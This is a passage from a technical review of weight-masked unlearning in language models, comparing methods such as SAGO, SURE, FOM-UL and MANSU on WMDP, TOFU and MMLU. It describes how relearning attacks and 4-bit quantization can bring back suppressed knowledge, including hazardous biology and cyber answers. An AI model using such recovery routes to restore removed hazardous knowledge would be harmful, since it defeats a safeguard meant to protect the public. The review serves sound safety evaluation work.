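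Later work suggests that avoiding conflict between the forget and retain gradients matters more than avoiding it weight by weight. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, use the same sign test but apply the retain gradient wherever the signs differ, a method they call SAGO. They compare it with PCGrad, which removes the part of each module's forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient and uses no mask. The table gives accuracy after unlearning the biology part of WMDP with SimNPO and a retain loss.

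| | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary combined gradient | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| PCGrad | 28.7% | 56.4% |
| SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% |

SAGO recovered 30.7 MMLU points, and PCGrad alone recovered 29.7. The sign rule made more difference on RWKU, a second unlearning test. When Xiao and colleagues used NPO there, the score on knowledge close to the target was 41.7 with SAGO and 28.4 with PCGrad, although SAGO removed slightly less of the target knowledge.

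Single weights may also be too fine a unit for this kind of filter. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a model forget that Paris is the capital of France and used the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy to decide which updates to block. They then measured the damage to a third fact, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, as a percentage of the forgetting that carried over to a rephrased Paris fact. It was 33 per cent when they blocked single weights and 5 per cent when they blocked whole rows and columns. The damage fell along rows and columns, but its position within them varied from fact to fact, so a filter on single weights missed much of it. This was an illustration on one weight matrix, not a benchmark result.

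Conflict between the two gradients may also explain why freezing weights with a small combined gradient can help. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a forget gradient of 5 and a retain gradient of −4.9 add up to only 0.1. Updating such a weight helps one goal and harms the other. However, gradients of 0.05 and 0.05 also add up to 0.1 but don't conflict, so the argument applies only to weights that matter to at least one of the two losses. Bai and colleagues' method drops the weakest directions in each matrix's gradient, not single weights, and chooses them again at every step. Its average gain on TOFU was 0.0125.

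### Ten other ways to choose the mask

Qian and colleagues compared Intervention Score with nine other scoring rules and a random mask, all for choosing among value vectors. The table shows J for some of these rules minus J for the random mask. The first row is Intervention Score with a fixed mask. Its LACUNA result is available only as an average over the two objectives, which was 1.12 above random.

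| Rule | Natural-TOFU: NPO | Natural-TOFU: SimNPO | LACUNA: NPO | LACUNA: SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Score | +0.003 | +0.002 | – | – |
| GRAIL (gradient-based) | +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.51 | +0.55 |
| FILA | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.26 | +0.57 |
| MemFlex | −0.090 | −0.203 | +1.27 | +0.71 |
| Projected Causal | −0.106 | −0.125 | +1.43 | +0.30 |
| WAGLE | −0.132 | −0.291 | +1.15 | +0.44 |

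On Natural-TOFU, choosing at random did almost as well as the best rule and much better than WAGLE or MemFlex. Late revision raises Intervention Score's lead over random to 0.005 under NPO and 0.007 under SimNPO, but those totals add results from two separate sets of runs, so they are not direct comparisons. A control that ranked vectors by estimated storage also did worse than random, by 0.028 under NPO and 0.155 under SimNPO.

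On LACUNA, by contrast, all five rules in the table do much better than random. This cannot be because they found vectors with more planted weights, since LACUNA scatters those weights evenly. One possible reason is that LACUNA's forget and retain questions are about different kinds of detail. Some neurons may respond to only one kind, so a scoring rule could pick them out, which it could not do with TOFU's more uniform questions.

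Qian and colleagues also compared their full method, including revision, directly with three selected rules for each objective on LACUNA. The full method had the higher mean J in all six comparisons, by 0.43 to 0.85 under NPO and 0.50 to 0.57 under SimNPO. These leads are uncertain because, under NPO, Projected Causal averaged 6.54 in the earlier set of 12 runs and 5.76 in this one, a difference larger than the 0.43 by which it lost.

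Under gradient difference, five of the eight other rules beat the full method, with Projected Causal ahead of it by 7.1 points. Most of this deficit came from birth cities, where all eight rules beat it by 5.9 to 28.5 points. After seeing the results, Qian and colleagues left out birth cities, which put their method ahead of Projected Causal by 0.014. With new seeds, Projected Causal was ahead again, by 0.86. The comparison included neither a random mask nor a full update, so it cannot show whether any of the rules was worth using.

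All these masks cover only the columns of MLP output matrices. Sondej and colleagues found that changing those matrices damaged general ability and contributed little to forgetting. Changing the matrices that feed a neuron's activation function worked best, probably because it can switch the neuron off. These masks therefore leave out the most useful weights, and ranking the value vectors better cannot make up for that.

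## Does masked unlearning last?

Nearly all the scores so far come from testing a model right after unlearning, on questions much like those in its forget set. Once a model is in use, people word their questions differently, and developers fine-tune it for new tasks or compress it to save memory. Each of these can bring back answers that unlearning had suppressed.

### What the checks measure

Changing the question format tests whether unlearning removed a fact or only stopped the model from giving it in one format. A model may no longer complete a sentence about an athlete's sport but still pick the right sport from four options. Guessing would score 25 per cent on average, so only higher scores suggest that some of the knowledge remains.

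A relearning test retrains the unlearned model on part of the forget set and then tests it on the rest. If the facts are independent of one another, the training examples don't help the model answer the test questions, so any accuracy above the guessing rate must come from knowledge still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) retrains on 80 per cent of the forget set and tests on the other 20 per cent, with the two parts chosen to share as little information as possible. It reports the accuracy after retraining as well as the gain, which is sensible because the gain alone can mislead. A model that rises from 50 to 55 per cent gains less than one that rises from 25 to 40, but it still knows more at the end. The leakage test on LACUNA, in which the oracle mask leaked least, instead retrained on people outside the forget set and used knowledge that had been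 planted.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a few permitted values. Comparing an unlearned model before and after quantization mainly shows whether the unlearning changes were large enough to survive rounding. A model can pass this test and still contain the knowledge, either because large changes elsewhere in the model suppress it or because unlearning had little effect even before quantization.

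### Why a narrow mask could help or hurt

If a model assembles a fact in a few early layers and many later components turn it into an answer, a mask that limits updates to those early layers could remove the fact for every kind of question. Limiting updates to one later component would leave the others able to produce the answer.

A narrow mask also allows larger changes to each weight. If the Euclidean norm of the update stays the same, concentrating the update in 1 per cent of the weights makes each change ten times larger. But AdamW doesn't enlarge the changes by itself, so the developer has to raise the learning rate or train for longer.

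Masked unlearning may not last because the weights outside the mask may hold another copy of the fact. Unlearning can counteract that copy but not change it, as with the frozen neuron in the earlier example. A full update could change every copy, but it might not.

### Finding the MLPs that look up facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, based their mask on the idea that MLPs in early layers look up attributes, such as an athlete's sport, and add them to the model's representation of the athlete's name. Later components, they argue, extract the attribute and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, which favours components that extract attributes over those that look them up. In Gemma-7B, both methods gave the highest scores to late MLPs.

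Guo and colleagues located the lookup MLPs by training probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after a given layer. They used 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. Probe accuracy rose steeply across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they selected the MLPs in those layers. Some attention heads in those layers also affected the representation, but the team left them out because earlier research attributed the lookup mainly to MLPs.

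Probes need a small set of possible answers, which CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, does not have. For CounterFact, Guo and colleagues used path patching, which corrupts the signal from one component to another and leaves the other paths alone. The procedure has two stages:

1. Corrupt the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output. The components that most change the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one form the extraction mechanism.
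2. Corrupt the path from each MLP to the extraction mechanism. Select the MLPs that change the same gap by more than 0.02.

The resulting mask is broad. For one CounterFact task, the lookup MLPs held 1.13 billion weights. Causal tracing selected 36 per cent of them, and attribution patching selected only 9 per cent.

Most of the experiments edit facts instead of removing them. In the main experiment, the model learns a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes, while other losses preserve its behavior on the remaining athletes and general text. This gives the model a specific replacement answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about unlearning. The lookup, causal tracing, attribution patching and random masks all contained the same number of parameters. Guo and colleagues also tried updating every weight, all MLPs, and randomly chosen MLPs.

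### Other question formats and relearning

Models edited with the lookup mask gave the new sport in multiple-choice questions more often than models edited with the other masks, by a margin of more than 40 per cent. The masks differed much less when the task was to reassign every athlete in one sport to golf.

Only one task was unlearning in the usual sense. That task required the model to stop naming the sport of basketball players and keep its answers about everyone else. The table shows the share of correct answers.

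| Weights updated | Basketball players, original format | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Random mask | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| All weights | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |

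With the attribution patching mask, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but picked it from a list 77 per cent of the time, which shows why the second format matters. The lookup mask did best, though the full update was not far behind, and both scored below the guessing rate of 25 per cent. Such scores mean that the models were avoiding basketball, which they could do without forgetting anything about individual players, since nobody in the retain set plays it.

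The random mask doesn't work as a control here, because the model trained with it had hardly unlearned anything even in the original format. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup mask, causal tracing and the full update, but reused the causal tracing rate for the random mask. A different rate might have produced more forgetting.

For the relearning test, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the original answers, while those edited with the lookup mask recovered about 20 per cent. If these are plain accuracies, 20 per cent is below the one third expected from guessing among three sports, which suggests that the models still gave the wrong sport introduced by the edit for many athletes.

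The contrast with causal tracing is large, but Guo and colleagues describe the full update, all MLPs, and both kinds of random selection as "competitive" with the lookup mask in this test. The test is therefore better evidence against choosing weights by causal tracing than for choosing the lookup mask over a random one. The evidence also comes from a single task, since relearning was trivial when all the forgotten athletes shared a sport, and on CounterFact no more than 7 per cent of the forgotten facts returned under any mask.

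Probes on the edited models seem to support the lookup account. Probes on early layers still identified the true sport almost perfectly after editing with causal tracing or attribution patching, and were least accurate after editing with the lookup mask. Much of this difference follows from which layers were updated. Updating only late layers can't change the activations of earlier ones, so an early probe finds the same information as before. The lookup mask updates the layers where the probes had first found that information. In Gemma-2-9B, the full update and random MLPs gave probe results close to those of the lookup mask.

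These numbers come from the 2024 preprint. The conference version, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), draws the same conclusions in its abstract. An earlier workshop paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), found that automated localization needed smaller edits than manual localization but produced much less robust unlearning. Manual localization would be laborious for a developer who handles many unlearning requests, because the lookup MLPs would have to be found by hand for each kind of fact.

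### What rounding does to a small change

Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and a 4-bit format stores them on a uniform grid of 16 values. The 15 steps between those values are each 0.2/15 = 0.0133 wide. If unlearning changes a weight by 0.0001, the chance that it crosses a rounding boundary is 0.0001/0.0133, or 0.75 per cent. More than 99 per cent of weights changed by this amount therefore round to the same value as in the original model. With 8 bits, the steps are 0.00078 wide and the chance rises to 13 per cent.

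Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that compressing a model by rounding its weights can restore unlearned knowledge. They used gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter books. When the objective included a retain term, the models kept on average 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed the results little. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, which adjust the rounding to sample text, did not prevent the knowledge from returning.

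This explanation omits the weights that do cross a boundary, each of which jumps by a whole step, 133 times its original change. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, these rare jumps preserve the average change, so rounding concentrates the update in a few weights more than it deletes it. Rounding also shifts each weight by about 0.0033 on average, 33 times the unlearning change. This noise may disrupt suppression that relies on many tiny adjustments working together, which would also explain the recovery.

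### SURE: large steps in a few modules

Larger weight changes could make unlearning last longer, but the high learning rate used to produce them damages the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined a high rate with a mask in a method called SURE. It scores each attention head or feed-forward block by the norm of its forget gradient and updates only the top 1, 5 or 10 per cent of these modules. The norm combines contributions from all the weights in a module, so a large module can score higher than a small one whose individual weights matter more. The learning rate is 0.0001, ten times the rate they used for ordinary unlearning.

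The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the books. The original model scored 99.8 before compression and 85.3 after, and a model trained without the books scored 14.3 before and 13.6 after.

| Objective | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: 4-bit | SURE: before | SURE: 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
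| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 23.8 | 75.6 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| NPO, retain training | 3.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 22.6 | 70.9 | 17.6 | 16.1 |

(The prediction penalty discourages any change in the model's predictions on the retain set.)

SURE prevented the recovery of verbatim text with all four objectives. But with NPO and the prediction penalty, the compressed SURE model could still answer questions about the books as well as the compressed original model, scoring 36.9 compared with 36.8.

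After compression, scores on the retain questions were also 6 to 16 points lower with SURE than with ordinary unlearning. When used with gradient ascent and retain training, SURE reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 even before compression.

Zhang and colleagues tested the mask's effect by removing it and keeping the high learning rate. With three objectives, retention fell to between 0 and 1.6, compared with 46 to 49 with the mask. With NPO and retain training, however, removing the mask raised retention from 46.1 to 54.2, and the model answered fewer questions about the books correctly, but its fluency and general factual knowledge suffered more damage.

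Zhang and colleagues did not compare SURE with a random mask of the same size. Its resistance to rounding probably comes more from the learning rate than from the mask. On the news articles, they varied the selection from the top 1 per cent of modules to the top 50 per cent, and none of the models recovered the knowledge after rounding.

### Choosing layers with a forget-to-retain ratio

SURE chooses modules without using the retain set. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) introduces FOM-UL, which ranks layers by the norm of the forget gradient divided by the norm of the retain gradient. It starts with a few of the highest-ranked layers and adds the next one if the model still reproduces too much of the forget set. The objective combines gradient ascent, retain training, and a term that pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's.

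Ranjan and colleagues measured memorization and retention in a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a scale from 0 to 10. Lower memorization and higher retention are better.

| Method | Memorization: before | Memorization: 8-bit | Memorization: 4-bit | Retention: before | Retention: 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain training | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 | 2.36 | 2.00 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
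| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 2.90 | 2.04 |

FOM-UL forgot more than SURE at first, but 4-bit compression removed the difference. Compression nearly doubled FOM-UL's memorization score, raised SURE's by half, and eliminated most of FOM-UL's lead in retention. Prompts designed to draw out the forgotten material succeeded 11.6 per cent of the time with FOM-UL, compared with 16.5 per cent with SURE.

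Ranjan and colleagues compared their chosen layers with early layers and with a larger selection, but not with a random selection of the same size. It is also unclear what the mask covers. They report 7 million trainable parameters for Llama-2-7B, but a single attention matrix in that model has 16.8 million, so training cannot have updated a whole attention matrix, let alone a whole layer. None of these tests involved retraining, so they don't show whether the forgetting would survive it. The same is true of WAGLE's better selectivity on TOFU and WMDP, which was measured right after unlearning.

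### A minimum size for every change

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculate that a narrow mask alone cannot solve the rounding problem. They estimate that updating every weight in Llama-3.1-8B can change each one by only about 0.0000022 before the retain loss rises by more than a small amount. To survive 4-bit rounding, the change would need to be about 0.00084, or 380 times as large. Updating only 3.2 per cent of the weights would allow changes 5.6 times as large, but these would still be about 70 times too small.

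Their method, MANSU, therefore sets a minimum size for every change:

1. Run the model on 50 forget questions with right and wrong answers, and use integrated gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference in output. Select the MLPs with the largest incoming totals.
2. Train only these MLPs with gradient ascent and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on general questions. Freeze the weights that matter most to the retain set, as measured by Fisher information.
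3. After training, enlarge any change smaller than the minimum until it reaches it, keeping its sign.

At the published learning rate of 0.000001 and a maximum of 30 training steps, AdamW moves a weight by roughly 0.00003, far below the minimum change. Training therefore determines little more than the direction of each change, and the last step increases its size to the minimum. One passage in the appendix instead describes the last step as undoing changes below the minimum. At these settings, that would return nearly every weight to its original value, so that version can't have produced the results.

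The size of the mask is uncertain too. The main text lists ten MLPs and the appendix lists five. Sadhu and colleagues report that 3.2 per cent of the model's weights end up changed, but even five MLPs would hold 11 per cent. The minimum change size also doesn't guarantee that a change survives quantization. It is 0.7 times the smallest gap between permitted values, so even where those values are closest together, a change of this size would cross a rounding boundary only about 70 per cent of the time.

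The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 0.25, and MMLU scores before compression.

| Method | Weights updated | WMDP: before | WMDP: 4-bit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.763 | – | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent | All | 0.260 | 0.310 | 0.235 |
| Gradient ascent | MLPs in layers 14–16 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.483 |
| NPO | All | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.563 |
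| SimNPO | All | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.295 |
| MANSU | Selected MLPs | 0.430 | 0.390 | 0.573 |
| MANSU | Random MLPs, same size | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.470 |
| MANSU without the minimum | Selected MLPs | 0.513 | 0.505 | 0.471 |

Compression lowered MANSU's accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 0.040, which would be only 12 answers even with 300 test questions. General ability held up well, with MMLU falling by 0.030 and a test of instruction following falling from 0.560 to 0.551. But full-parameter NPO came close to MANSU on every measure, and compression didn't undo its forgetting either. In Qwen-3-8B, MANSU's forgetting also survived compression but was shallow. Accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.617 before compression and was 0.581 afterward.

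Masking alone did not prevent recovery. When gradient ascent updated only three MLPs, with no minimum update size, accuracy rose by 0.027 after compression. Recovery was generally much smaller here than with the verbatim text Zhang and colleagues tested, although Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on the cyber questions rose from 0.270 to 0.403 with SimNPO.

Sadhu and colleagues ran an equal-size random control with one random seed. Accuracy in the random-MLP model also fell after compression, by 0.024, so unlearning could survive compression without the selected MLPs. The selected MLPs gave more forgetting and a much higher MMLU score, which is some evidence that location matters for selectivity. The comparison is harder to trust because leaving out the minimum size for weight changes lowered MMLU from 0.573 to 0.471. It is hard to see why enlarging hundreds of millions of weight changes after training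 would protect general knowledge.

Sadhu and colleagues argue that MANSU erases knowledge instead of hiding it. As evidence, they repeat the attribution analysis after unlearning and measure how much the original circuit's scores changed. Relative to the original scores, the change was 1.143 for MANSU and 0.743 for the random MLPs. The measure favours MANSU because it examines the circuit that MANSU was free to update. It also doesn't distinguish precise erasure from general damage, since SimNPO, which halved the model's MMLU score, had a change of 1.433.
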